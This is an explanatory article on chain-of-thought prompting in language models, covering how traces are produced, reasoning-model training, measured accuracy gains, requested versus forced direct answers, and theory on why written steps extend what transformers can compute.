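# Chain-of-thought prompting and whether its steps amount to deliberation

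## What chain-of-thought prompting is

Chain-of-thought prompting is a technique for getting a large language model, the kind of program behind assistants such as ChatGPT, to write out intermediate steps before it gives an answer. The user either shows the model a few solved problems with the working included, or adds an instruction such as "Let's think step by step". This changes only the text the model receives, not the model itself. Wei, Wang and colleagues at Google Research introduced the technique in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022) and found that it made very large models much better at problems that take several steps, such as arithmetic word problems. The written steps are called the chain of thought, or trace for short, and an answer with no written steps before it is called a direct answer.

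Since 2022, traces have gone from a prompting trick to a standard part of how AI systems work. Companies now train models to write them without being asked, and a trace can run to thousands of words, including false starts and revisions. Traces look much like a person working through a problem. How deep the resemblance goes is disputed, and the dispute is hard to follow without some idea of how a model produces text.

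### How a language model produces text

A language model takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token, a word or piece of a word, that could come next. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in the standard textbook *Speech and Language Processing*, use the phrase "So long and thanks for" as an example. In their toy version, which has a vocabulary of only four words, the model's network gives "all" a score of 1.2, "the" 0.9, "your" 0.1 and "that" −0.5. To turn these scores into probabilities, the program raises the number e to the power of each score and divides each result by the total of the results. That gives "all" 44%, "the" 33%, "your" 15% and "that" 8%. A real model does the same calculation over a vocabulary of many thousands of tokens.

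The program then has to pick one. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, here "all", so the same input produces the same output. Sampling draws a token at random in proportion to the probabilities, so "the" comes up about one time in three. A setting called temperature divides the scores before they are converted to probabilities, and lowering it makes the most probable token more likely to be drawn. At a temperature of 0.5 the probability of "all" rises to 59%, and at 0.1 it reaches 95%, which is close to greedy decoding. Products usually use sampling, because greedy text tends to be bland and repetitive. The early chain-of-thought experiments mostly used greedy decoding, which rules out random sampling as the cause of a change in the answer.

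Whichever rule it follows, the program adds the chosen token to the end of the text and runs the model again on the longer text. After "all" is added, the most probable next token is "the", at 77%. This repeats until the model produces a token that marks the end. The model's input therefore includes its own output from the second generated token onwards.

This loop allows written steps to influence the answer. When answering directly, the model produces the answer from the question alone, with probability P(answer | question). With a trace, it first produces steps from the question and then an answer from both, with probability P(answer | question, steps). The steps become extra input, but they aren't guaranteed to affect the answer, since a network can give part of its input almost no weight.

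### Two ways to ask for steps

Around 2020, people usually gave language models tasks through few-shot prompting, which meant putting a few solved examples before the question and letting the model continue the pattern. Each example contained only a question and its answer. Wei and colleagues kept this format but added the steps leading to each answer.

In one of their examples, Roger has five tennis balls and buys two cans of three. The standard format gives only the answer, 11. The chain-of-thought format first works out that two cans hold six balls and that five and six make 11. The model is then asked how many apples a cafeteria has if it had 23, used 20 to make lunch and bought 6 more. After the standard example, the model answered 27. After the chain-of-thought example, it wrote that 23 − 20 = 3 and that 3 + 6 = 9, and correctly answered 9.

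Wei and colleagues used the same eight handwritten examples for most of their arithmetic tests. Two other members of the team wrote their own versions of the working, and those helped too, so the technique did not depend on one person's wording. The comparison with thinking has been part of the subject from the start. The researchers called the text a chain of thought rather than a solution or an explanation because explanations usually come after an answer, and they wanted to capture the idea that the text "mimics a step-by-step thought process".

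In *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022) showed that the examples were unnecessary. They wrote "Let's think step by step" where the answer would normally begin, and the model continued with steps. The same sentence worked for arithmetic, date puzzles and questions about coin flips, though carefully written examples still gave better results.

Their procedure had two stages. First, the model produced the steps. Then the researchers joined the question, the steps and a phrase such as "Therefore, the answer (arabic numerals) is", and ran the model on the combined text to get a number. The generation loop normally feeds the steps back into the model without a break. Doing this by hand makes it possible to edit the steps first and see whether the answer changes.

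### Reasoning models

Both prompt formats require someone to ask for the steps, whereas developers train a reasoning model to write a long trace without being asked. OpenAI presented the first prominent example, o1, in *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) and credited the model's results to reinforcement learning, training in which a program tries things out and a reward signal strengthens whatever scored well. The announcement gave few details, but four months later the Chinese company DeepSeek published its own method in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025).

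Language models get most of their knowledge by imitation, which differs from reinforcement learning. In pretraining, a model predicts each token in turn across an enormous amount of existing text, much of it from the web. The penalty for each prediction is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. It is 0.82 if that probability was 44% and 2.53 if it was 8%. Training adjusts the network to reduce the average penalty. After every prediction, as Jurafsky and Martin explain, the procedure discards the model's guess and supplies the true text before moving on. Training a model on worked solutions written by people usually goes the same way. The target is always what a person wrote, so a sound solution by a different route counts as a string of errors.

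DeepSeek's experimental model, R1-Zero, learned from its own attempts. For each question the model sampled 16 complete outputs, each with a trace and an answer. An automatic checker rewarded an output for a correct final answer, which it could establish by comparing a number with the known result or by running a program against test cases. It gave a further reward for putting the trace and the answer between the right markers. The training procedure then compared the 16 with one another. Each output received an advantage, equal to its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation:

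A = (r − mean of r) / standard deviation of r

Suppose all 16 outputs have the right format and four have the right answer. Each of the four gets an advantage of about +1.7, and each of the other twelve gets about −0.6. The update makes the four correct outputs, including their traces, more probable and the other twelve less probable, within limits on how much the model can change at once. R1-Zero had no human-written traces to copy at this stage. The checker did not evaluate the content of the steps, so a trace with a mistake in the middle and a correct final answer received the same reward as a flawless one.

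During this training, the traces grew steadily longer, from hundreds of tokens to thousands, and passages of checking and backtracking became more common. DeepSeek's researchers highlighted an example in which an intermediate version of the model was solving an equation with nested square roots. Partway through the algebra, it wrote "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here" and started again from the original equation. Around the same time, the word "wait" suddenly became more frequent in the model's traces. The researchers took this as a sign that the model had developed new strategies by itself.

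The reward can explain part of that. If outputs with a second look ended in the right answer more often, training would have made second looks more common. The reward explains less of the tone. The phrases presumably came from pretraining, since people write like that, and DeepSeek's prompt had described an assistant that "first thinks about the reasoning process in the mind". A chatty, self-correcting style is therefore weak evidence about the underlying process.

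R1-Zero's traces were hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese. DeepSeek therefore began training R1, the model it released to the public, on thousands of examples in a conversational, human-like style, and later added a reward for keeping to one language. The reward slightly lowered performance, but DeepSeek kept it because people preferred the result, so some of what makes R1's traces read naturally is there for the reader's benefit.

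Current flagship models write traces by default. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide*, developers cannot switch off what the company calls thinking on either model. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* rules out "none" as a reasoning effort setting on GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol, though three other models in the family accept it. Google's *Gemini thinking* lists thinking as on by default for every model in its table except one small, older one. But Anthropic's *Steering thinking* warns developers that a simple factual question may still get a reply with no trace.

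These defaults create two problems for anyone who wants to study traces. First, it has become hard to get a direct answer, once the normal output of a language model, from the strongest systems. In Anthropic's tests, Claude Fable 5.2 still produced a trace at medium effort or above when told to answer directly. Second, the traces themselves are mostly hidden. OpenAI hid o1's raw trace and showed users a summary written by a model. Anthropic and Google likewise supply a summary or nothing. The text under a heading like "thinking" is therefore often a summary, and studying the trace itself generally requires an open model such as R1 or the developer's cooperation.

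### Reliance, disclosure and faithfulness

People who ask whether a trace is "real" tend to conflate several properties. One is reliance, the degree to which the final answer changes when the written steps change. For example, a diner might add up a restaurant bill on a napkin, where a friend secretly changes a 12 to a 21. The payment relied on the napkin if the diner then pays nine pounds too much, but not if the diner had already seen the total on the till and pays that.

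A trace discloses a factor if it mentions that factor and the factor demonstrably influenced the answer. A manager who hires an old friend's son may write an accurate memo about the son's degree and experience. If the manager would have rejected the same application under another name, the friendship influenced the decision and the memo fails to disclose it.

Faithfulness is how well a trace matches the process that produced the answer, and it includes both reliance and disclosure. For example, a woman choosing between two flats might score each for price, light and distance from work, then pick the one with the higher total. Her score sheet is faithful if the total determined her choice and nothing missing from the sheet influenced her. If she instead fell for one flat at the viewing and filled in the scores to fit, the sheet is a post-hoc rationalisation, a justification for a choice she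 had already made. A sheet can also be only partly faithful. If she followed the total but had given one flat a higher score for light because the owner was baking bread when she visited, her decision relied on the sheet, but the sheet did not disclose the bread's influence on the score.

Wei and colleagues read 50 traces in which LaMDA, a Google language model, had reached the right answer to a word problem, and found the steps sound in all but two. This doesn't settle whether the model needed the steps, because it could write a correct derivation and still reach its answer some other way. The researchers described the trace as a window that suggests how a model might have arrived at its answer, and they left open what computation actually supports the answer. OpenAI similarly wrote that o1's hidden trace would let the company "read the mind" of the model, "assuming it is faithful and legible".

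A trace reads like someone thinking a problem through, but that resemblance doesn't establish what caused the answer. Experiments can investigate the cause by changing the steps or the question. The resemblance also doesn't establish whether the model deliberated as a person does, by treating considerations as reasons for and against. That question could remain open even if writing steps helped the model a great deal and the model accurately reported what influenced its answer.

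## How much written steps improve answers

Researchers measure the gain from written steps by subtracting a model's accuracy when it answers directly from its accuracy on the same questions when it writes steps first. If a model solves 60 of 100 problems with steps and 45 without, the gain is 15 percentage points. This is a net figure, since the steps may have corrected 20 wrong answers and spoiled five right ones. The measurement also depends on the model writing no steps when it is asked to answer directly.

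### The first results

The best-known early results come from GSM8K, a collection of grade-school maths problems that take several steps to solve. Wei and colleagues tested models of different sizes, comparing prompts whose examples gave only answers with prompts whose examples also showed the working. A model's size is its number of parameters, the adjustable numbers in its network.

| Model | Parameters | Direct answers | With steps | Gain |
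|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 6.7 billion | 4.0% | 2.4% | −1.6 |
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 15.6% | 46.9% | +31.3 |
| PaLM | 8 billion | 4.9% | 4.1% | −0.8 |
| PaLM | 62 billion | 9.6% | 29.9% | +20.3 |
| PaLM | 540 billion | 17.9% | 56.9% | +39.0 |

The largest versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 and Google's PaLM roughly tripled their scores when they wrote out steps. Most models under 10 billion parameters did slightly worse with steps, because the steps they wrote were fluent but illogical. Even the middle-sized PaLM often went wrong. Given a problem about how many 6-inch pieces Tracy could cut from 4 feet of wire, it multiplied 4 by 6 and answered 24. The largest PaLM first converted the 4 feet to 48 inches and got 8.

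Kojima and colleagues tested the same large GPT-3 model without examples, adding only the sentence "Let's think step by step" to the prompt. Its accuracy on GSM8K rose from 10.4% to 40.7%. On MultiArith, a set of easier problems that still need more than one calculation, it rose from 17.7% to 78.7%.

In both papers, written steps sometimes made no difference or lowered accuracy. On problems that need a single calculation, Wei and colleagues found that GPT-3's accuracy fell from 90.9% to 88.8% with steps, while the largest PaLM's stayed at 94.1%. A model that already gets 94% right can gain at most six points, which partly explains these results. But GPT-3 also lost about six points in one study and four in the other on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, where it had much more room to improve.

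One of Kojima and colleagues' results shows that the measured gain from written steps can depend heavily on how the model is prompted for a direct answer. StrategyQA asks yes-or-no questions that require combining facts, such as whether a pear would sink in water. With a cue tailored to the answer format, GPT-3 scored 12.7% directly and 54.8% with steps, an apparent gain of 42 points. With the plain cue "The answer is", it scored 54.3% directly and 52.3% with steps, a loss of two points. Guessing would get about half of such questions right, so the 12.7% score presumably reflects replies in the wrong form rather than a lack of knowledge.

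### Which tasks benefit

For *To CoT or not to CoT?*, Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2024) searched more than 4,600 papers from three conferences. They found 110 that compared chain-of-thought (CoT) prompting with direct answers, with 1,218 comparisons in all. Written steps added an average of 14.2 points on symbolic tasks, such as sorting words or tracking the state of a coin, 12.3 on maths and 6.9 on logic. On all other tasks together, average accuracy was 56.1% without steps and 56.8% with them.

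The team then tested 14 models on 20 datasets and found much the same division. One dataset was MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam that covers subjects from law to physics. As much as 95% of the total gain on MMLU came from questions where either the question or the model's reply contained an equals sign. The equals sign is a crude marker, since a model can write an equation where none is needed, but the result makes it hard to argue that written steps improve answers across subjects in general.

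Written steps sometimes helped outside maths and logic too. Sprague and colleagues checked 182 pairings of a model with a dataset on knowledge, commonsense or informal reasoning, and 59 showed a statistically significant gain. Nearly half of those were on MMLU and its harder successor, where maths accounts for most of the gain. But 10 of the 14 models improved on StrategyQA, which was built from questions that break down into parts.

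In a further experiment that helps explain the pattern, the researchers had models turn each maths problem into a short Python program and then work out its result. For many models and datasets, most of the gain came from working through the program step by step rather than from having it. Running the program in a Python interpreter usually did better still. Written steps therefore seem to help most when a problem has many small operations to carry out and keep track of. A typical CommonsenseQA question, by contrast, asks where on a river someone could fill an upright cup on a sunny day, which takes very little calculation.

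Sprague and colleagues studied prompting, while more recent tests have used models with a built-in thinking mode that researchers can switch on and off. Some of these tests found that thinking lowers accuracy. *SyntaxBench* (2026) covers character-level tasks such as recognising palindromes. After a single example, Qwen3.6-27B did better on it with thinking off, while Gemma4-31B did equally well either way on four tasks it had almost mastered. On the commonsense questions of *BrainBench* (2026), thinking helped on questions about what a speaker meant but hurt on some trick questions about physics. On those trick questions, the model's first answer was sometimes right, and a longer trace allowed it to switch to a wrong one.

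Garden-path sentences, such as "The old man the boats", lead readers to misinterpret them at first. *Comparing Human and Language Models Sentence Processing Difficulties on Complex Structures* (2025) found that thinking reduced accuracy on these more often than on other difficult sentences, where it generally helped the larger models. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) reports that reasoning models failed more often when they wrote longer traces about what other people believe. Capping the length of the traces reduced the problem, which suggests that the extra text caused some of the failures, and that the correlation didn't arise only because hard questions draw out longer traces.

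### Models that write steps anyway

Telling a model to think step by step matters less than it used to, at least for models trained on a lot of worked solutions. Pushkin, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve*, gave three fairly small models the GSM8K problems with no instruction and let them reply as they liked. Adding "Let's think step by step" raised accuracy from 83.8% to 86.1% for Mathstral, a model specialised in maths, and from 88.6% to 90.9% for Qwen2.5-7B. Llama-3.1-8B, a general-purpose model, still gained a lot, from 67.3% to 81.4%.

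Worked examples from the dataset, the format that had tripled GPT-3's score, lowered the scores of Mathstral and Qwen2.5-7B. With them, Mathstral reached at most 74.2% and Qwen2.5-7B 87.6%. Pushkin and colleagues think imitating the style and layout of someone else's solutions distracts a model that already has a workable style of its own.

One of Llama's replies suggests why it still benefited from the instruction. Asked about the amount of water in a mixture of two drinks, the model opened with "16 liters", worked its way to the correct answer of 15, then kept writing and returned to 16. An instruction to put the working first at least prevents the model from starting with an answer it hasn't worked out.

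The 2.3-point gains for Mathstral and Qwen2.5-7B measure only the effect of the sentence, because these models usually write steps with or without it. To measure the effect of the steps, researchers have to stop the model from writing them, and asking is often not enough. In *Thinking Inertia*, Lei, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested six models with the thinking mode off or at its lowest setting and told them to "Give the final answer directly without any reasoning." On maths problems with open-ended answers, 62% of the replies still contained at least one visible step, compared with about 5% on multiple-choice questions and close to zero on yes-or-no questions.

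Question format accounts for some of this difference. Lei and colleagues rewrote multiple-choice questions with numerical answers in two other forms and tested Qwen3-32B on all three, again with thinking off. The model gave a bare answer to 10.5% of the multiple-choice questions, 62.5% of the versions where it judged whether a proposed answer was right, and none of the versions where it had to produce the number itself.

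The researchers also tried a stronger method on four of the models. They began the reply themselves with "The answer is" and an open box, so the model had to continue from there. Average accuracy on the open-ended maths problems fell to 32.8%, from 83.8% with thinking simply turned off. On yes-or-no questions it fell by only nine points. The missing steps probably don't explain the whole 51-point drop, since some replies left the box empty or never closed it. Even so, much of these models' ability on open-ended maths seems to depend on being able to write before answering.

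### Requested and forced answers

Researchers disagree about which models benefit most from written steps. Wei and colleagues found that only very large models gained. Lennart Meincke and colleagues concluded in a 2025 report that the technique helps older and smaller models most, and dedicated reasoning models hardly at all. In *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought*, Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026) suspected that the disagreement arose partly because models asked for direct answers could still write out steps. They reviewed 20 published comparisons of prompting methods and found that only four had restricted what the model could write in the direct condition.

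The study compares two kinds of direct answer. For a requested answer, the researchers prompt the model to give only its final answer. For a forced answer, they write the opening of the answer box into the model's reply and let the model write at most 16 more tokens, which leaves almost no room for steps.

The main panel consisted of 29 open-weight models, which anyone can download, with up to 35 billion parameters. They answered questions from GSM8K, competition problems from MATH-500, and logic and language tasks from BIG-Bench Hard. Each question came in 24 randomly drawn prompt templates, which varied the wording and layout so that the results would not depend on one phrasing. Six larger models and Qwen4-Max, a commercial model from Alibaba with its reasoning mode turned off, were tested under the same conditions.

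Ariel and colleagues counted a requested answer as long if it ran past 16 tokens, the limit for forced answers. On average, 43% of the panel's requested answers were long on each of the two maths benchmarks, and 32% on BIG-Bench Hard. A long answer may be only padding, so the team had another language model read a sample of 2,525 answers and checked its judgements against two people's. Around two thirds of the long maths answers included a real step towards the solution, such as a calculation, while almost none of the short ones did.

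Models sometimes wrote steps when asked for a direct answer, and these steps improved their answers. On the MATH-500 questions where this happened, 38.0% of the answers were right, compared with 17.7% when models were forced to answer directly and 46.9% when they were asked for steps. Comparing requested direct answers with requested steps therefore understates how much steps help, especially for the models that most often wrote steps in both cases.

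Rewording the request showed the contamination within single models. With no instruction about working, nearly every requested answer on GSM8K was long. When the prompt forbade showing any working "under any circumstances", a third were still long. Across the six wordings, a model's requested accuracy rose and fell with its share of long answers, while average forced accuracy stayed between 22.8% and 25.1%.

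Models differ widely in how often they do this, so whether direct answers are requested or forced also changes how the models compare. Ariel and colleagues checked which model in every pair gained more from written steps. Switching from requested to forced direct answers reversed the result for 21% of pairs on MATH-500, 20% on GSM8K and 18% on BIG-Bench Hard. Switching between two templates reversed only 4% to 8%. Some reversals involved nearly tied models, but many didn't. On MATH-500, 314 pairs had gains more than five points apart by both measures, and 50 of these changed order.

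Which models seem to benefit from written steps depends on how their direct answers are obtained. On MATH-500, the gain from steps rose by about 1.07 points for every extra point of a model's direct accuracy when measured against forced answers, but by only 0.03 points when measured against requested answers. Capable models therefore seem to gain little from steps partly because they already write steps in the direct condition. The difference between kinds of task is more consistent across the two measures. On BIG-Bench Hard, symbolic tasks gained 14.5 points more than language tasks by the requested measure and 18.2 points more by the forced one.

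The early results are probably less affected, because Wei and colleagues prompted for direct answers with examples that contained only answers. Ariel and colleagues found that five such examples cut the share of long replies on GSM8K from 43.7% to 4.0%.

### Correcting for hidden steps

Ariel and colleagues also worked out a simple correction. Let C be a model's accuracy with steps, F its accuracy with forced answers and w the share of its requested answers that are long. Suppose that long requested answers are as accurate as answers with steps, and that short ones are as accurate as forced answers. Requested accuracy is then wC + (1 − w)F, and the gain over requested answers is:

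C − [wC + (1 − w)F] = (1 − w)(C − F)

A model's gain over requested answers should equal its gain over forced answers multiplied by 1 − w, where w is the share of requested answers that are long. Qwen4-Max gained 16.0 points over forced answers on the 398 MATH-500 problems with numerical answers, and 79% of its requested answers were long. Its gain over requested answers should therefore be 16.0 × (1 − 0.79), or 3.4 points. The measured gain was 2.7 points, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 3.9. Nearly all of the difference between the two gains came from steps that the model wrote even though the prompt had asked for none.

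The two assumptions are only approximately true. In the median panel model, long requested answers on MATH-500 closed just under half of the gap between forced accuracy and accuracy with steps. The correction probably suits Qwen4-Max better because every long maths answer the team sampled from it contained a real step. The correction was still useful for the panel. On MATH-500, the forced and requested gains put 84 of the 406 pairs in different orders without the correction, and 24 with it. On GSM8K, the number fell from 83 to 48.

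The correction based on the share of long answers failed on HotpotQA, a benchmark held back as a final test. Its questions require combining facts from several Wikipedia passages, and many of the answers are long names. A reply could therefore easily pass 16 tokens without containing a step, and only a fifth of the long replies contained one. There was also very little gain to correct, since steps raised average accuracy by 0.9 points over requested direct answers and lowered it by 1.3 points compared with forced ones. The choice of direct answer still reversed 21% of pairs, but the share of long answers couldn't explain why.

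### What a small gain can mean

Ariel and colleagues tested Qwen4-Max on 100 questions per benchmark, and their results show that similar gains can have different causes. The gains in the table are calculated from unrounded accuracies, so subtracting the rounded accuracies gives slightly different values in some cases.

| Benchmark | Requested | Forced | With steps | Gain over requested | Gain over forced |
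|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 94.9% | 90.2% | 96.3% | 1.4 | 6.1 |
| MATH-500 | 95.5% | 83.9% | 98.9% | 3.3 | 15.0 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 84.0% | 75.9% | 92.0% | 8.0 | 16.2 |
| HotpotQA | 63.5% | 63.9% | 66.0% | 2.4 | 2.0 |

Steps gave this model similarly small gains over requested answers on MATH-500 and HotpotQA. On MATH-500, however, the model had already written long replies to 76% of the questions in the requested condition, so the small gain mostly shows that the instruction to write steps adds little. The gain over forced answers was 15 points. On HotpotQA, the model rarely wrote more than the answer in the requested condition, and the gain was about two points over either baseline. This is reasonable evidence that steps add little for this model on questions of that kind.

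On GSM8K, accuracy was already close to the ceiling. Answers forced without steps were wrong 9.8% of the time and answers with steps 3.7%, so steps removed more than half of the errors, a gain of 6.1 points. The same gain would remove a much smaller share of the errors for a model that started at 30% accuracy.

Forced answers aren't a perfect baseline either. One panel model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, wrote working in very few of its requested answers on MATH-500, yet it scored 36.2% on requested answers and 50.7% on forced ones. Beginning a model's reply can evidently change its answers for reasons unrelated to steps. The right comparison also depends on the purpose. For a company that plans to ask Qwen4-Max for short answers to maths questions, the requested figure is the relevant one, and it shows that adding "Let's think step by step" would help little. The forced figure is more useful for judging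 whether the model needs to write anything before answering.

Written steps give a model useful intermediate results and also let it produce more tokens before answering. Forcing it to answer immediately removes both, so even a large gain over forced answers does not show how much each contributed.

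## Why writing steps helps

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which turn each token of the input into a vector, a long list of numbers, and update these vectors through a stack of layers. In each layer, an attention mechanism brings information into each vector from earlier positions in the text, and a second component then transforms each vector separately. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into scores for the next token. The largest GPT-3 has 96 layers, so it goes through 96 rounds of updates before every token, whether that token is "the" or the answer to a hard maths problem.

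A longer input gives each layer more positions to process in parallel, but it doesn't add layers. An operation that depends on the result of another has to happen in a later layer. After the last layer, the model must produce a token from whatever it has computed by then.

Researchers have seen this limit inside real models. *Opening the Black Box* (Pan, Liang and colleagues, 2026), a survey, describes how Biran and colleagues studied questions that chain two facts, such as who is married to the singer of a certain song. Early layers identified the singer, and later layers used that to look up the spouse. Many wrong answers arose because the model identified the singer too late in the stack. The researchers corrected some of these errors by copying the result from a later layer back into an earlier one and rerunning the remaining layers. The survey also describes a small transformer that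 Brinkmann and colleagues trained to find paths through tree diagrams. It climbed one level of the tree per layer.

Writing a step does much the same as copying a result back. The model works out an intermediate result by its last layer and produces it as a token. On the next run, that token enters at the first layer and can go through all 96 layers again. A trace of 100 tokens therefore allows up to about 9,600 rounds in sequence instead of 96. The text also works as memory, because attention can find a written result at any later point. Cabannes and colleagues, also covered in the survey, found attention components that specialise in this, which they called iteration heads. In a counting task, such a head reads "Step 4" while the model is producing "Step 5".

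Each token the model writes passes on only a little information. A token chosen from a vocabulary of 100,000 conveys at most about 17 bits, far less than the vector used to choose it. If the model doesn't write something down, it has to work it out again or retrieve it from the lower layers at earlier positions.

### A coin and five cups

One task Wei and colleagues used is to determine whether a coin is still heads up after several people have each flipped it or left it alone. Suppose the coin starts heads up, Ana flips it, Ben doesn't, and Carla and Dev both do. A model that writes the state after each person produces "tails, tails, heads, tails". Each entry depends only on the previous entry and what one person did, so the work per token stays small even with 400 people. A model that answers directly has to process the whole list in one forward pass.

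The coin problem has a shortcut, however. The result depends only on whether the number of flips is odd or even, not on their order, so three flips turn heads into tails. The worked example that Wei and colleagues gave their models uses this shortcut. It counts Maybelle's single flip, notes that one is an odd number and concludes that the coin is tails up. Attention can count the flips across the whole list at once. A transformer of fixed depth can solve this odd-or-even problem, known as parity, if the numbers inside the network become slightly more precise as inputs get longer. Pan and colleagues give parity as an example of something a fixed-depth transformer cannot solve, which is true only if the precision is also fixed.

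A shell game with five cups is harder, because the order of the swaps matters. If a pea is under cup 1, swapping cups 1 and 2 and then cups 2 and 3 moves it to position 3. The same swaps in the opposite order move it to position 2. A network can save time by working out the combined effect of each neighbouring pair of swaps, then of each pair of pairs, and so on. Eight swaps take three rounds of this, a thousand take ten, and a million take twenty. The number of rounds therefore grows slowly with the number of swaps, while the number of layers stays fixed. Nobody has found a way to track five cups in a fixed number of rounds without an enormous network, and most complexity theorists believe there is none. With four cups or fewer, there is a shortcut. A model that writes the pea's position after every swap needs only one small operation per line.

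### What the theory establishes

In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2024), William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal worked out how much written steps add to what a transformer can compute. They consider what happens as the input length, n, grows, since any particular model may handle short inputs. They assume that the number of layers is fixed and that the precision of the model's internal numbers grows with the logarithm of n.

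| Written steps before the answer | What a fixed-depth transformer can compute |
|---|---|
| None | At most the problems in TC0, a class that circuits of fixed depth can solve if their gates can count |
| About log n | Only slightly more |
| Proportional to n | Everything a finite-state machine can recognise |
| Polynomial in n | Exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time |

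A finite-state machine reads its input once, from left to right, and stores only its current state, which is one of a fixed set. The coin requires two states and the pea requires five. Polynomial time, the usual standard for solving a problem efficiently on a computer, means that the number of operations grows no faster than some fixed power of n.

For the results in the last two rows, Merrill and Sabharwal assume a slightly generalised form of normalisation, the rescaling of vectors inside each transformer layer. The claim that transformers cannot simulate finite-state machines without steps depends on the conjecture that TC0 is smaller than the neighbouring class NC1, which most specialists believe but nobody has proved.

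In *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024), Zhiyuan Li and colleagues used a stricter model, in which the transformer's internal numbers have fixed precision. Such a transformer cannot even compute parity when it answers directly. With T written steps, it can solve any problem that a circuit of about T logic gates can solve, because it can write the output of one gate at a time and look up the earlier outputs it needs. They also trained small transformers on tasks such as combining long sequences of rearrangements. Written steps raised accuracy sharply, especially for models with few layers.

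The work closest to school maths is *Towards Revealing the Mystery behind Chain of Thought* (2023), in which Guhao Feng and colleagues studied arithmetic expressions and systems of linear equations. If the same conjecture about TC0 holds, a fixed-depth transformer that answers these problems directly must grow faster than any polynomial as the problems get longer. A transformer of constant size can solve them all if it writes out the usual derivation. The small gains on commonsense questions are consistent with this, since those questions require few operations that depend on earlier results.

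These results show what a network could do with some setting of its parameters, but training may not find that setting. Pan and colleagues cite a study in which Stechly and colleagues asked models to plan how to restack blocks. Worked examples helped only when they closely resembled the test problems. The gains faded quickly on problems more complex than the examples, even though the same procedure would have solved them.

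Real models also make mistakes, which the theory leaves out. If a model gets each step right 95% of the time and never corrects itself, it will get ten steps in a row right only about 60% of the time. Wei and colleagues read 50 traces in which LaMDA had reached a wrong answer and found that 46% were almost correct, with a calculation error, a mixed-up symbol or one missing step. The other 54% had major errors in understanding or coherence.

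### Voting over several traces

Since a single trace can go wrong at any step, it helps to sample several. When a model writes steps first, its probability of reaching a given answer is a sum over all the traces z it might write:

P(answer | question) = Σ P(z | question) × P(answer | question, z)

When a model writes steps first, its probability of giving a particular answer is a sum over all the traces it could write. Each term is the probability of writing a trace multiplied by the probability of giving the answer after it. The model calculates the probability of giving that answer directly, without steps, separately, and the two probabilities can differ widely.

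Suppose a model could write only three traces for the cafeteria problem, whose correct answer is 9. One has a probability of 40% and ends in 27, while the other two have probabilities of 35% and 25% and end in 9. The most probable trace gives the wrong answer, but the model has a 60% chance of reaching the right one. A real model has too many possible traces for anyone to add up their probabilities this way. But because each sampled trace is drawn at random according to its probability, the share of samples that end in 9 estimates the total probability of 9.

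Xuezhi Wang and colleagues introduced this method in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (2022). They sampled up to 40 traces per question, threw away the steps and took the most common final answer. This raised the largest PaLM's accuracy on GSM8K from 56.5% to 74.4%.

Voting helps only if the right answer is the model's most probable one. If wrong samples all give the same answer, a majority vote of 11 samples raises accuracy from 60% for a single sample to about 75%, but it lowers accuracy from 40% to about 25%. Voting also counts only final answers, so two traces that contradict each other halfway through count equally if they both end in 9.

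### Form, content and extra tokens

A written step could help because of what it contains, because its format prompts the right kind of response, or because more tokens mean more computation. Wei and colleagues tried to separate these explanations by changing the worked examples in the prompt for LaMDA and PaLM.

In one version of chain-of-thought prompting, the examples showed only an equation before the answer. This helped with problems of one or two steps but not much on GSM8K. Finding the equation often takes most of the reasoning. To count the keystrokes needed to type the numbers from 1 to 500, for example, you first have to work out that there are nine one-digit numbers, 90 two-digit numbers and 401 three-digit numbers. Only then can you write 9 + 90 × 2 + 401 × 3. A model that has to write the equation first must do that reasoning within its layers.

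Another version replaced the steps with as many dots as there were characters in the equation. This gave the model extra tokens with no useful content, and it did about as well as when it answered directly. A third version put the steps after the answer. If the examples helped only by prompting the model to use relevant knowledge, they should have worked in this order too, but accuracy again stayed close to that of direct answers. For these models, the benefit depended on the content of the steps coming before the answer.

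The style of the examples mattered much less. One researcher rewrote them tersely, with lines like "5 * 4 = 20 new computers were added" instead of several short sentences, and the terse versions also beat direct answers by a large margin.

Examples can help even when their logic is wrong. In *Towards Understanding Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (2023), Boshi Wang and colleagues wrote examples with invalid steps, such as subtracting one sister's chocolates from the other's in a problem that called for adding them. Models given these examples kept more than 80% of the performance they had with valid ones. Performance fell much further when the steps were irrelevant to the question or came in the wrong order.

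This result doesn't show that the content of a trace is unimportant, because the invalid steps were in the prompt and the models' own traces were still mostly coherent. The models seem to have learned what kind of text to write from the demonstrations, and how to do the arithmetic from pretraining. Kojima and colleagues' prompt "Let's think step by step" also suggests this, since it worked without demonstrations. Prompts with bad examples don't test whether a model can reach the right answer after an error in its own trace.

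Putting a row of dots between the question and the answer can help in some cases. *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (2024), by Jacob Pfau, William Merrill and Samuel Bowman, describes small transformers trained from scratch on artificial problems, such as deciding whether any three items in a list add up to zero. With the dots, the models solved lists that they couldn't reliably solve without them. Teaching the models to use the dots was hard, and required not only examples with dots but also examples that spelled out the separate checks in a form the models could carry out in parallel.

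A list of 12 items contains 220 possible triples, and each can be checked independently of the others. Each dot gives the layers one more position at which to do some of these checks, and the final position can then collect the results. But a dot can't carry a result back to the first layer for the next run, because it is the same symbol whatever the model has just computed. Filler tokens therefore add room for parallel work but don't increase the number of sequential rounds.

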